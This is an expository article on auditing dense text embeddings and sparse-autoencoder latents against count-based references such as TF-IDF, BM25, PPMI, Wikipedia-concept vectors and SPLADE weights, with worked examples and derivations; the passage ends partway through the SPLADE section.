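# Using count-based word vectors to check what text embeddings encode

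## Count vectors, dense embeddings and sparse autoencoders

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a passage, so that passages with related meanings get similar lists. Search engines use embeddings to find passages that answer a query without repeating its words, and other software uses them to group documents or spot near-duplicates. Comparing two embeddings gives a single similarity score, which doesn't show why the passages are similar. A score of 0.83 could come from a shared subject, a place name that occurs in both passages, or only the fact that both are press releases. The embeddings themselves don't help much in explaining the score, because the positions in each list aren't labelled.

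Older programs compared texts by counting named features, such as words. The kind of audit described here compares these count vectors with dense embeddings, whose dimensions have no names, to find out what the embeddings encode.

### Vectors made of counts

A count vector has one position for each item on a list chosen in advance. The textbook chapter *Vector Semantics and Embeddings* counts four words, *battle*, *good*, *fool* and *wit*, in Shakespeare's plays. *As You Like It* becomes [1, 114, 36, 20] and *Julius Caesar* becomes [7, 62, 1, 2]. The third number is the count of *fool* in every play's vector. This makes it a named dimension, because its meaning is fixed before any vectors are compared. A realistic vocabulary has tens of thousands of words, and any one text lacks most of them, so a real count vector is almost all zeros.

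The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{|u|\,|v|}$$

For count vectors, cosine similarity ranges from 0 (no items in common) to 1 (the same proportions). The two plays score 0.945, which is high for a comedy and a political tragedy. The numerator is a sum over named dimensions, so we can see that the score is high because of *good*, which contributes 7,068 of the total of 7,151. The search engine gives no such breakdown for its score of 0.83.

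TF-IDF deals with words like *good* by weighting each count according to how few documents contain the word:

$$w_{t,d}=\text{tf}_{t,d}\times\ln\frac{N}{\text{df}_t}$$

Here tf is the count of word *t* in document *d*, N is the number of documents, and df is the number of documents that contain the word. The logarithm is the inverse document frequency, or IDF. A word in 100 of 10,000 documents has an IDF of ln 100 = 4.6. The textbook chapter uses base-10 logarithms, which would make it 2, but changing the base multiplies every IDF by the same factor. *Good* occurs in all 37 of Shakespeare's plays, so its IDF is zero and so is its weight. *Romeo* and *action* each occur 113 times in the plays, but *Romeo* occurs in only one play and *action* in 31, so *Romeo* gets a substantial weight and *action* gets very little.

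BM25, a standard scoring rule for keyword search, keeps the IDF and changes what repetition is worth. In the form that Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, give, a document's score for a query is a sum over the query's words, and a word that occurs *c* times in the document adds

$$\frac{(k_1+1)\,c}{c+k_1\lambda}\times\text{IDF},\qquad \lambda=1+b\left(\frac{\ell}{\bar{\ell}}-1\right)$$

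where ℓ is the document's length, ℓ̄ is the average length in the collection, and λ is therefore 1 for a document of average length. The constant b sets how strongly the formula discounts long documents, and k₁ sets how soon further repetitions stop mattering. The IDF has a slightly different form, log((N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)) with n documents containing the word, which gives 4.59 for the word above. Keeping each word's term of the sum, for every word in the document and not only those in a query, yields a document vector with BM25 weights.

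The choice between these weightings matters mainly when a word repeats. The table shows this for the same word in a document of average length, with k₁ = 1.2.

| Occurrences | TF-IDF, raw count | TF-IDF, count replaced by 1 + log₁₀(count) | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 46 | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 461 | 13.8 | 10.0 |

These weights describe documents. To describe a word, one counts the words found near it, commonly within four places on either side. Raw counts again favour whatever is common, and pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the observed rate with the rate that chance predicts. Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, a set of lecture slides, gives it for a word *w* and a context word *c* as

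$$\text{PMI}(w,c)=\log_2\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}$$

Take a corpus with a million word–neighbour pairs, in which *covered* is the word in 1,000 and *bridge* is the neighbour in 2,000. If the two were independent, 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 pairs would join them. If the corpus has 50 such pairs, the ratio is 25 and the PMI is log₂ 25 = 4.6. (That this matches the IDF above is an accident of the two logarithm bases.)

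Positive PMI (PPMI) replaces negative PMI values with zero because negative values are hard to estimate reliably. Two words that each make up a millionth of a corpus would co-occur by chance once in a trillion pairs, and hardly any corpus is large enough to show that they co-occur less often than that. Tables of PMI values are closely related mathematically to some learned word vectors, which is partly why it is reasonable to compare learned vectors with counts.

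### How a dense embedding comes about

A dense embedding has hundreds or thousands of positions, nearly all of them nonzero, and nobody assigns them meanings in advance. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each. These vectors depend on context, so *bank* has a different vector near *river* than near *loan*. Pooling then turns the token vectors into a single vector for the text. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) gives the two usual methods as averaging the token vectors and taking the vector of one special marker that represents the whole passage. A search engine compares the pooled vectors of the query and the passage by cosine or by dot product, which is the cosine without the division by the vectors' lengths.

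What makes the scores useful is training on pairs that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. A common loss for a query *q* with matching passage *d⁺* is

$$-\ln\frac{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{d}e^{s(q,d)/\tau}}$$

where *s* is the similarity score, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over the matching passage and a batch of others. The loss falls when the right passage scores higher and the wrong ones lower.

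That formula uses only similarity scores, which partly explains why single positions are hard to interpret. Applying the same rotation R to every embedding changes the numbers at each position but leaves every score unchanged, because (Ru)·(Rv) = u·v. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, make a similar argument about word embeddings, where a later layer can undo any such transformation, and say that these embeddings have a non-privileged basis. Position 212 of a given embedding could still have a meaning, but there is no particular reason to expect one, so it makes more sense to look for meaning in directions, i.e. weighted combinations of many positions.

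A further difficulty is that the directions may outnumber the positions. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition and demonstrated it with small networks. They trained a network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, all five got a direction, arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in this pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, so the features interfere, and one at full strength looks like its neighbour at about a third of full strength. Rarely active features are seldom active together, so the benefit of storing more of them can outweigh the interference. High-dimensional spaces also have much more room than the plane, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions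 grows exponentially with the dimension.

Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear what generalises to large models, but there is suggestive evidence from real networks. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the same idea to text embeddings. They treat each feature as spread over several positions and each position as shared by several features.

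### Taking an embedding apart

If an embedding really is a sum of a few directions drawn from a long list, one can try to recover the list. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that attempts this. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) supplies convenient sizes: embeddings with 1,024 positions, 12,288 latents (entries in the learned list), and 32 latents active per sentence. The common top-k version works like this:

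1. The encoder takes the embedding *x*, subtracts a learned offset *b*, and multiplies by a matrix: $W_{enc}(x-b)$. This gives 12,288 scores, one per latent.
2. The top-k rule keeps the 32 largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Call the result *z*.
3. The decoder has one vector of 1,024 numbers for each latent. It multiplies the 32 active ones by their scores, adds them up and puts the offset back: $\hat{x}=W_{dec}z+b$.
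4. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset to reduce the reconstruction loss $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$, the squared distance between the original embedding and the rebuilt one.

A sparse autoencoder, as in *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025), selects K vectors from a set of n and uses their weighted sum to rebuild the input. The loss doesn't measure meaning, but the hope is that building each input from a few reusable vectors will make those vectors interpretable.

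Earlier versions had no top-k rule and instead added a penalty to the loss for the total size of the activations. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) note that this penalty also shrinks activations that should stay large, and they found that the top-k rule gave better reconstructions at the same sparsity. They also describe dead latents, which stop activating during training. Up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest autoencoder with them. A fixed k also allows every text the same number of active latents, even though some texts contain more than others. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a variant that applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of inputs, so the number can vary between inputs. It ranged from one to more than 80.

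The reconstruction is never exact, so an audit of the latents alone misses whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. In *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, the missing part is under 8% of the variance. Park and colleagues, who trained on about 8.8 million web passages and half a million queries, lost 19% of the variance when they allowed 32 latents per text. Searching with the rebuilt vectors lowered the mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the position of the first correct passage, counting only the top ten) from 0.411 to 0.328. With 128 latents, the loss was 11% and the score 0.371, but the latents were harder to interpret. Given nine passages that strongly activate a latent and one that doesn't, a language model picked out the odd one 86% of the time at 32 latents and 76% at 128.

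### Token vectors or pooled vectors

One can train a sparse autoencoder on token vectors before pooling or on the pooled vector for the whole text. Park and colleagues, and O'Neill and colleagues, trained on pooled vectors. Their latents decompose the vector that the search engine stores, but each latent belongs to the text as a whole and can't be traced to a particular word. Clavié and colleagues trained on token vectors, with 32,768 latents and 16 active per token, and then summed each latent's activations over the text. Training on token vectors lets one see which token activated a latent. Some latents track a single word, such as *bridge*.

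However, the summed latents are not a breakdown of the pooled embedding. The top-k rule isn't linear, so encoding each token and then adding gives a different result from pooling first and encoding once. A 200-token passage can activate up to 3,200 latents (200 × 16) when each token is encoded separately, but perhaps 32 when the pooled embedding is encoded.

Clavié and colleagues tested the embedding model Contriever on LIMIT, a search benchmark that is easy for keyword matching and very hard for single-vector embeddings. Comparing Contriever's pooled vectors in the normal way found 2.7% of the relevant documents within the top 20 results. Scoring the same model's summed token latents with BM25 raised that to 51%. The scoring rule changed along with the representation, so pooling alone may not account for the gap. Still, finding a word in the token vectors is poor evidence that the word is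 usable in the pooled vector.

The same procedure scored lower on token vectors from BERT, a general language model without search training. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.245 across 15 search datasets with BERT's vectors and 0.474 with Contriever's. So the structure that makes latents useful for search seems to come largely from the training on matched texts.

### Names before and names after

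A latent has only an index, such as 4384, until someone examines the texts that activate it and gives it a name. O'Neill and colleagues automated this with two language models. The first received the five abstracts that activated a latent most strongly, along with some that didn't activate it, and generated a label. The second used only that label to predict whether the latent would be active on other abstracts. The median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science and 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy, depending on the autoencoder.

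Those scores are decent, but a wrong explanation can also score well. Gao and colleagues describe a feature from earlier work that was active at the end of *don't stop* and *can't stop*. The explanation "all instances of *stop*" scored well anyway, because the score depended mostly on covering the cases where the feature was active and penalised false alarms too little. A count dimension for *stop* avoids this problem, because one can compute it for every text in the collection and see exactly which texts contain the word but don't activate the latent, or the reverse.

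The price is that counts only cover what somebody thought to list. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that sparse autoencoders are at their best in finding concepts that the researcher couldn't have specified, and have done worse than simple baselines at detecting concepts specified in advance. A count vector is entirely of the specified kind. With that limit, an audit can ask three things:

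1. Is the named information present in the embedding? For example, can a simple model tell from the dense vector alone whether the passage contains *bridge*?
2. Does a given latent match a name? Latent 4384 might be active on the passages that contain *bridge* and on no others, or on passages about rivers generally.
3. Does the learned representation do more than the counts? If BM25 weights predict or retrieve just as well, the latents may be an expensive way of listing words.

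A yes to one of these questions doesn't imply a yes to the others. Information can be present in an embedding without a matching latent. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn against treating an inactive latent as evidence that information is absent, because an autoencoder may split one concept over several latents or a more specialised latent may absorb it. A test for presence should therefore examine the dense embedding itself.

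They also treat the claim that a model uses a feature in its computation as a separate one, with its own tests. Showing that the embeddings of the two passages with the score of 0.83 both encode the place name makes the name a possible explanation for the score. Finding out whether it was the reason requires a further experiment, such as removing the name and scoring the passages again.

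## Why word counts are a fair reference for learned vectors

Comparing an embedding with counts is informative only if we have reason to expect them to agree. We have strong reason to expect this of older embeddings, which give each word a single vector, because those vectors are approximately compressed rows of a table of co-occurrence counts. For one popular training method, this follows from a few lines of calculus.

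### From skip-gram to PMI

The training method is skip-gram with negative sampling, part of a program called word2vec. It gives each word *w* one vector and each context word *c* another, and trains both on a guessing task. The program takes a real pair from the corpus, such as *covered* with its neighbour *bridge*. It then makes *k* fake pairs by keeping *covered* and drawing the neighbour at random, with common words more likely to come up. The model's estimate of the probability that a pair is real depends only on the dot product of the two vectors:

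$$\sigma(\vec w\cdot\vec c)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\vec w\cdot\vec c}}$$

Training pushes this number up for real pairs and down for fake ones. In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), Levy and Goldberg worked out which dot products are optimal for this task. Here #(w,c) is the number of times the pair (w,c) occurs, #(w) and #(c) are the total counts of w and c, and |D| is the number of pairs in the corpus.

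1. Training presents the pair (w,c) as real #(w,c) times. It presents the same pair as a fake about k·#(w)·#(c)/|D| times, which is k times the number that chance predicts.
2. If we call the dot product x, the part of the training objective that depends on x is
$$\ell(x)=\#(w,c)\,\log\sigma(x)+k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\,\log\sigma(-x)$$
3. At the maximum the derivative is zero, which gives
$$\#(w,c)\,\sigma(-x)=k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\,\sigma(x)$$
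4. Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = eˣ, this becomes
$$e^{x}=\frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)}\cdot\frac1k$$
5. The first fraction is the ratio inside the PMI formula, so taking logarithms gives
$$\vec w\cdot\vec c=\text{PMI}(w,c)-\log k$$

In the earlier example, *covered* and *bridge* formed 50 pairs where chance predicted 2. With k = 5, training presents the pair as real 50 times and as fake about 10 times, so the best estimate of the probability that it is real is 50/60, or 5/6. σ(x) equals 5/6 when x = ln 5 ≈ 1.61. This is the pair's PMI minus log k, ln 25 − ln 5, with PMI now measured in natural logarithms.

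The most important assumption is in step 2, which treats x as a number that training can set freely for each pair. Changing the vector for *covered* changes its dot product with every context word at once, so the products are only independent if the vectors have enough dimensions. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia vocabulary had 189,533 words, which makes a table of about 36 billion cells, but two sets of 1,000-dimensional vectors contain only about 379 million numbers. Training therefore can't match every cell exactly, and it fits frequent pairs more closely because an error on a frequent pair affects the objective more.

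The derivation draws fake neighbours in proportion to their frequency, but word2vec first raises the frequencies to the power 0.75, which changes the PMI formula slightly. A pair that never occurs has a PMI of minus infinity, which no finite vectors can match. In practice, a value such as −5 is good enough because it makes the estimated probability tiny.

Levy and Goldberg also measured how far trained vectors fall short of the optimum. With 100 dimensions, the objective was 31% from its optimal value for k = 1 and 39% for k = 5. With 1,000 dimensions, it was about 7% off for both. The gap was less than 0.0001% for a table of PPMI values shifted down by log k before the negative values were set to zero. This is a good argument for using PPMI as the reference for vectors of this kind, since zeroing the negative cells barely changes the model's objective.

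But closeness to the optimum isn't the same as usefulness. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to compress a matrix with the least squared error, missed the optimum by 24% to 266%, yet its vectors best matched human ratings on both word-similarity tests. Its margins over the best skip-gram vectors were small (0.691 against 0.666 on one test, 0.735 against 0.716 on the other).

The result also doesn't give names to the positions of a learned vector, because it determines only dot products.

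### Analogies without compression

Word2vec became famous partly for analogies. If you subtract the vector for *man* from the vector for *king* and add the vector for *woman*, the nearest remaining word is often *queen*. If learned vectors are compressed counts, the uncompressed counts should produce such analogies too. Levy and Goldberg (2014) tested this in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, using 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia. Their count vectors held PPMI values for the two words on each side, with a separate dimension for each position, so *bridge* immediately after the word and *bridge* two places before it were different contexts. These vectors had about 758,000 named dimensions, and the median word had nonzero values in 415 of them. The learned vectors came from word2vec, with 600 dimensions and the same window.

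At first, count vectors did much worse than learned vectors on analogies, mostly because of the arithmetic used to solve them. For vectors of length one, adding and subtracting vectors is equivalent to scoring each word by adding two cosines and subtracting a third, so one large term can outweigh the other two. In the analogy "*London* is to *England* as *Baghdad* is to *Iraq*", the answer should be similar to *England* and *Baghdad* but not to *London*. With the count vectors, *Mosul* scores 0.031 − 0.031 + 0.244 = 0.244 and *Iraq* scores 0.049 − 0.038 + 0.206 = 0.217. *Mosul* wins because it is closer to *Baghdad*, and this outweighs *Iraq*'s greater similarity to *England*. Levy and Goldberg therefore multiplied the two wanted similarities and divided by the unwanted one (plus 0.001, to avoid dividing by zero). *Iraq* then wins by 0.259 to 0.236.

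| Scoring rule | Vectors | 8,000 grammatical questions | 19,544 mixed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add and subtract | Learned | 54.0% | 62.7% |
| Add and subtract | PPMI counts | 29.0% | 45.1% |
| Multiply and divide | Learned | 59.1% | 66.7% |
| Multiply and divide | PPMI counts | 56.8% | 68.2% |

So the analogies are already in the counts, and Levy and Goldberg conclude that the embedding process preserves them rather than discovering them. I think the total scores support that conclusion, but the two kinds of vector didn't succeed on the same questions.

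The count vectors and the learned vectors both gave the right answer on 53.6% of the questions. Only the learned vectors were right on 11.1%, and only the count vectors on 11.6%. The count vectors were better at matching capitals to countries (92.7% against 77.6% on the larger set), while the learned vectors were better at past tenses (65.8% against 48.9%). Many of the count vectors' past-tense errors came from very common words. For example, *who* was the wrong answer 138 times with the count vectors and never with the learned ones.

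Because the dimensions are named, we can also see which contexts an analogy depends on. Levy and Goldberg multiplied the count vectors of two words that share some aspect, position by position, and listed the contexts with the largest products, which contribute most to the cosine.

| Word pair | Shared aspect | Top contexts |
|---|---|---|
| *woman*, *queen* | Female | estrid, ketevan, adeliza, nzinga |
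| *yen*, *ruble* | Currency | devalue, banknote, denominated, billion |
| *berlin*, *canberra* | Capital | hotshots, embassy, 1925-26, consulate-general |
| *sweetest*, *tallest* | Superlative | freshest, asia's, cleveland's, smartest |

Most of these make sense. Superlatives follow possessives, as in "Asia's tallest", and capitals have embassies. *Hotshots* is harder to explain. The list for *woman* and *queen* consists of rare names, such as Adeliza, a historical queen, because PMI gives rare contexts high values. Sorting the shared contexts by frequency instead brings up *she*, *her* and common women's names. The weighting therefore affects which dimensions appear to explain a similarity, even though the dimensions' labels are fixed.

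### Whether predicting beats counting

The near-tie on analogies conflicted with a large comparison from the same year. *Don't count, predict! A systematic comparison of context-counting vs. context-predicting semantic vectors* (Baroni, Dinu and Kruszewski, 2014) compared 36 sets of count vectors with 48 sets of word2vec vectors, all built from the same 2.8 billion tokens. The tasks were similarity ratings, synonym questions, grouping nouns into categories, judging which nouns suit a verb, and analogies. The learned vectors won by a large margin on most tasks, and the count vectors kept up only on the verb task. Baroni and colleagues had not expected this. They note that the count vectors did well in absolute terms, so the gap was not obviously due to a badly built baseline.

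The following year, in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, Levy, Goldberg and Dagan applied to count-based vectors several word2vec design choices that have little to do with neural networks. Word2vec gives nearby context words more weight than distant ones, randomly drops very common words, and flattens the frequencies from which it draws fake neighbours.

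A detail like the flattening can matter a lot. Suppose a corpus had only two context words, one with 10,000 occurrences and one with 16. The rare word's share is 0.16%. Raising both counts to the power 0.75 turns them into 1,000 and 8, which increases the share to 0.79%. PMI divides by this share, so the PMI of any pair with the rare word drops by about 2.3 (in base 2). This counteracts the bias toward rare words that put Queen Adeliza at the top of the list. Smoothed PMI raised scores by more than 3 points per task on average. When every method could tune a similar set of options, Levy and colleagues found that neither counting nor predicting was consistently better.

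The two results are compatible. Baroni and colleagues varied the window, weighting and compression of their count vectors, but the options they list don't include word2vec's smoothing or its dropping of common words. They also used CBOW, the other word2vec method, which predicts a word from the sum of its neighbours' vectors, so the derivation above doesn't directly apply to the vectors that performed best.

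A small recent comparison also shows no clear winner. In *Sparse PPMI Graph Averaging for Random Indexing Embeddings*, Loganathan, Anand and colleagues (2026) report that SVD-compressed PPMI scored 26.8% on family analogies from a corpus of fairy tales, compared with 25.7% for CBOW and 22.1% for skip-gram. These are single runs on 272 questions, and the top two methods differ by only three questions.

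Tuned counts and learned vectors draw on the same information, and for an audit this matters more than which method performs better. But the dispute over performance shows that poorly tuned counts can make a learned vector seem to encode more than it does.

### Deriving the geometry from the statistics

The PMI result identifies the table that the vectors compress, but it doesn't explain why the vectors should form parallelograms for analogies or any other particular shape. Two recent theories address this with assumptions about the table.

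*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) models a word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and male, coded as +1 and −1. Each attribute multiplies a pair's co-occurrence rate by its own factor, independently of the others. Suppose the factor for royalty is 1.5 when two words agree and 0.5 when they differ, and the factor for gender is 1.2 when they agree and 0.8 when they differ. Then *king* and *queen* co-occur at 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times the chance rate, and *king* and *man* at 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 times.

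PMI is the logarithm of this rate, so the product becomes a sum with one term per attribute. The PMI table for *d* attributes then has rank at most *d* + 1, however many words there are, and the coordinates of the word vectors are linear functions of the attributes plus a constant. The attributes of *king* minus those of *man* plus those of *woman* are exactly those of *queen*, so the vectors satisfy the same equation. Without the logarithm, the vectors have extra dimensions that depend on products of attributes, such as royal times male, and the analogy breaks.

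The model also explains the odd earlier finding that analogies still work when one deletes every sentence containing both words of a relevant pair, such as *king* and *queen*. With eight attributes, the model has 256 words and a co-occurrence table of 65,536 cells. Deleting all the pairs that differ only in gender empties 256 cells, and the remaining 99.6% still reflect gender. Korchinski and colleagues tried this on real co-occurrences for 10,000 words from Wikipedia, and analogy accuracy fell only slightly. They tested only static word vectors and mention large language models as motivation, because those models show similar linear structure.

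Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, extend the approach to attributes that vary continuously, such as time of year. Their main assumption is that how strongly two months are associated depends only on the interval between them. Each row of the 12-by-12 table of months is then the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are sine and cosine waves, and a word embedding keeps those with the largest eigenvalues, which here are the slowest waves. The slowest pair completes one cycle a year and places month *m* at

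$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi m}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi m}{12}\right)$$

which is a circle. Faster waves add ripples in further dimensions. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve instead, and a linear probe can read the year from it.

This work also relies on a result that loosens the assumption about dimensions. Some of the same researchers had shown in 2025 that word2vec-like models with limited dimensions learn the top eigenvectors of a matrix close to PMI, with cells

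$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

where P<sub>ij</sub> is the probability of the pair and P<sub>i</sub> and P<sub>j</sub> are those of the two words. For a pair that is 1.5 times as common as chance predicts, this gives 0.40 and PMI gives 0.41. However, the new quantity can never exceed 2. For *covered* and *bridge* it is 1.85, whereas the PMI is 3.22, so "close to PMI" holds for weak associations and much less well for strong ones.

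Karkada and colleagues found that the predicted shapes for months, years and the 48 contiguous US states agreed well with those in word embeddings, text embedding models and the internal vectors of large language models. They also deleted all co-occurrences between months from a Wikipedia table of 25,000 words. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle in the right order (the plot omits May), because words like *ski* and *beach* are also tied to seasons. So in count vectors, leaving a name off the list doesn't remove its information from the other dimensions.

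The proofs apply only to word embeddings, and for larger models the evidence is the match in shape. That match is suggestive, but arranging the months in a circle is also convenient for working out which month comes five months after November, so word counts may not be the only reason a language model learns that shape.

*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) comes closer to how language models train. Its table has a row for each word and a column for each preceding context, meaning all of the text so far, and each cell records whether the word ever follows that context. After centring, this table approximately determines the directions of the word and context vectors that ideal training would reach. The argument assumes that each context can have whatever vector suits it best, regardless of what the network could compute, and that the vectors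 have at least as many dimensions as there are words in the vocabulary. The table is also less useful to an auditor, because a column that stands for one exact passage is hardly a reusable label.

### Where contextual encoders can depart from counts

The word-embedding results all use one vector per word, which has to average over all the word's meanings. For example, *May* is both a month and an auxiliary verb, and a table of lower-cased words has one row for both. Karkada and colleagues show that a language model can use context to do better. When the prompt makes it clear that *May* is the month, the model's vectors for the months come closer to forming a circle from layer to layer. They don't yet have a theory of why this happens.

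A text encoder can also use word order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have identical word counts, so their count vectors have a cosine of 1, but an encoder can give them different vectors. None of these derivations covers a pooled vector for a whole passage, trained to match questions with answers. Counts are therefore a fair reference in the sense that they give a reasonable first expectation of what an embedding contains, and an audit looks for where the embedding differs from that expectation.

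Some departures from the count-based vectors will have causes other than context, though. In the analogy experiment, neither kind of vector could use context, and both came from the same corpus with the same window. Still, on 23% of the questions, one kind got the answer right and the other got it wrong.

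## Choosing the named dimensions

An audit can only find agreements that its reference vectors are able to express. The words and contexts of the earlier sections are two possible references, and there are several others. Take two sentences that report the same event:

- *Engineers repaired the bridge.*
- *Engineering crews mended the viaduct.*

A good text embedding gives these sentences similar vectors. Whether a count vector does so depends on what it counts.

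### Words, word pairs and strings of letters

The simplest reference has one dimension per word, usually with TF-IDF weights. The two sentences share only *the*. If each word counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, their cosine is 1/√(4 × 5) = 0.22, or zero without *the*. If an embedding puts the two sentences close together, the reason can't be a shared content word, but the counts don't show what it is.

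Word pairs add some information about order. With dimensions such as *dog bit* and *man bit*, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" no longer get the same vector. But pairs also make the list of dimensions much longer. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran a small search test on 5,210 web documents, using 27,677 dimensions for single words, 197,924 for pairs and 444,403 for triples. Using pairs instead of single words raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.37 to 0.39, and triples didn't raise it further.

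One can also count strings of letters, so that each dimension records whether a particular string of, say, four letters occurs in the text. *Engineers* and *engineering* share five such strings, from *engi* to *neer*, and the two sentences have 14 and 17 strings, so their cosine is 5/√(14 × 17) = 0.32. String counts pick up shared roots, misspellings, product codes and endings such as *-ing*. They suit an audit of token latents in particular, because many tokens are only pieces of words. They can't detect synonyms, and they find meaningless similarities, such as the one between *bridge* and *fridge*, which share two of their three strings.

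### Contexts, articles, categories and properties

A PPMI reference has one dimension per context word. To describe a whole text, one can average the PPMI rows of its words. A high value for *river* then means that the text's words tend to occur near *river*, whether or not the text mentions a river. *Bridge* and *viaduct* share many context words, so this reference can show that sentences containing them are related. It is worse at separating opposites such as *repaired* and *damaged*, which also occur in similar contexts, and its single row for *bridge* mixes river crossings with card games and dentistry. The list of context words can be fairly short. Eng1000, a set of vectors that neuroscientists developed to predict brain activity from stories, has 985 features, each measuring co-occurrence with a different word.

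Explicit Semantic Analysis (ESA) uses Wikipedia articles as its dimensions. Gabrilovich and Markovitch (2007), in *Computing Semantic Relatedness using Wikipedia-based Explicit Semantic Analysis*, represent any text as a weighted vector of concepts, where each concept is an article. In the description that Durusau (2012) quotes in *Explicit Semantic Analysis (ESA) using Wikipedia*, the entry for a word and an article is the word's TF-IDF weight in that article. It works like this:

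1. Treat every Wikipedia article as a document and compute TF-IDF weights for its words.
2. Read the table by word. The row for *viaduct* lists every article that uses the word, with its weight there.
3. For a longer text, add up the rows of its words, giving more weight to the words that matter most in the text.

An article about viaducts is likely to use *bridge* too, so both sentences get some weight on that article's dimension without sharing a noun. ESA's relatedness scores for word pairs correlated at 0.75 with human ratings, compared with 0.56 for latent semantic analysis, which compresses a table of word counts. ESA detects shared subject matter. It doesn't represent who did what to whom, and it has few useful dimensions for tone or grammar, because most encyclopedia articles are about things. Its dimension names are also less precise than they look, since a high value for *Viaduct*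 means that the text uses words from that article, as most texts about railways or aqueducts do.

Category counts are much coarser than counts of individual words. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that psychologists use, has a dictionary that sorts words into categories such as negative emotion. Each dimension is the share of a text's words in one category. These dimensions can show whether an embedding encodes tone, which individual words are too sparse to show well. But "not happy" adds to the count for positive emotion, and a word with two meanings always goes into the same categories. Sense-tagged text, in which annotators mark the meaning of each word where it appears, fixes the second problem. *Bow* the weapon and *bow* the front of a ship then add to different counts. Tagging is slow, and the collections are small. QVEC, a test for word vectors, uses counts of this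 kind.

Feature norms come from surveys rather than text. Researchers ask people to list properties of a concept and count how many people give each answer. If 18 of 30 people write "crosses water" for *bridge*, that dimension has the value 18. These counts can include facts that writers rarely state because readers already know them, such as the colour of a banana. The norms miss properties that people don't think to mention, and they mostly cover a limited set of concrete nouns. Because they describe concepts rather than passages, they are better suited to checking the embeddings of single words or short phrases.

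### Which references notice the paraphrase

Two decoys, *The fridge engineers despaired* and *Plumbers mended the tower*, make the example harder. Neither describes the same event as *Engineers repaired the bridge*. The table compares each sentence with that one by words (excluding *the*), by four-letter sequences, and by categories from a small dictionary made up for this example. The categories are occupation (*engineers*, *engineering*, *plumbers*), group (*crews*), repair (*repaired*, *mended*), structure (*bridge*, *viaduct*, *tower*), appliance (*fridge*) and emotion (*despaired*). Each value is the cosine between two vectors of ones and zeros.

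| Compared with *Engineers repaired the bridge* | Words | Four-letter runs | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Engineering crews mended the viaduct* | 0 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| *The fridge engineers despaired* | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| *Plumbers mended the tower* | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Word counts don't detect the paraphrase at all. Letter-run counts give it a positive score, but for a weak reason, and they give the sentence about despairing fridge engineers a much higher one. Category counts detect the paraphrase and give the fridge sentence a low score, but they don't distinguish a bridge from a tower, so the sentence about plumbers scores higher than the paraphrase. If an embedding ranks the paraphrase first, none of the three counts can explain that ranking alone.

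Auditors should choose their list of dimensions before looking at the embeddings it will be used to explain. We could easily write a fourth reference that gets everything right, such as the question "Does the text report repairs to a bridge?", but that would prove little because we would have chosen the question after seeing the sentences.

### SPLADE and the words it adds

Some representations have named positions whose values come from a neural network rather than from counting. SPLADE, a search model, has one position for each of the roughly 30,000 words and word pieces in the vocabulary of BERT. BERT learned to guess hidden words in a text, so at each token it can score every item in its vocabulary. If s<sub>ij</sub> is the score of item *j* at token *i*, the weight of *j* for the whole text in later versions of SPLADE is

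$$w_j=\max_i\ \ln\bigl(1+\max(0,s_{ij})\bigr)$$

The inner maximum replaces negative scores with zero. The logarithm keeps any one item from dominating, since a score of 4 becomes 1.6 and a score of 40 becomes only 3.7. The outer maximum takes the largest value across the tokens, whereas the original model summed them. Training rewards weights that rank matching documents first and penalizes nonzero weights so that most stay at zero.

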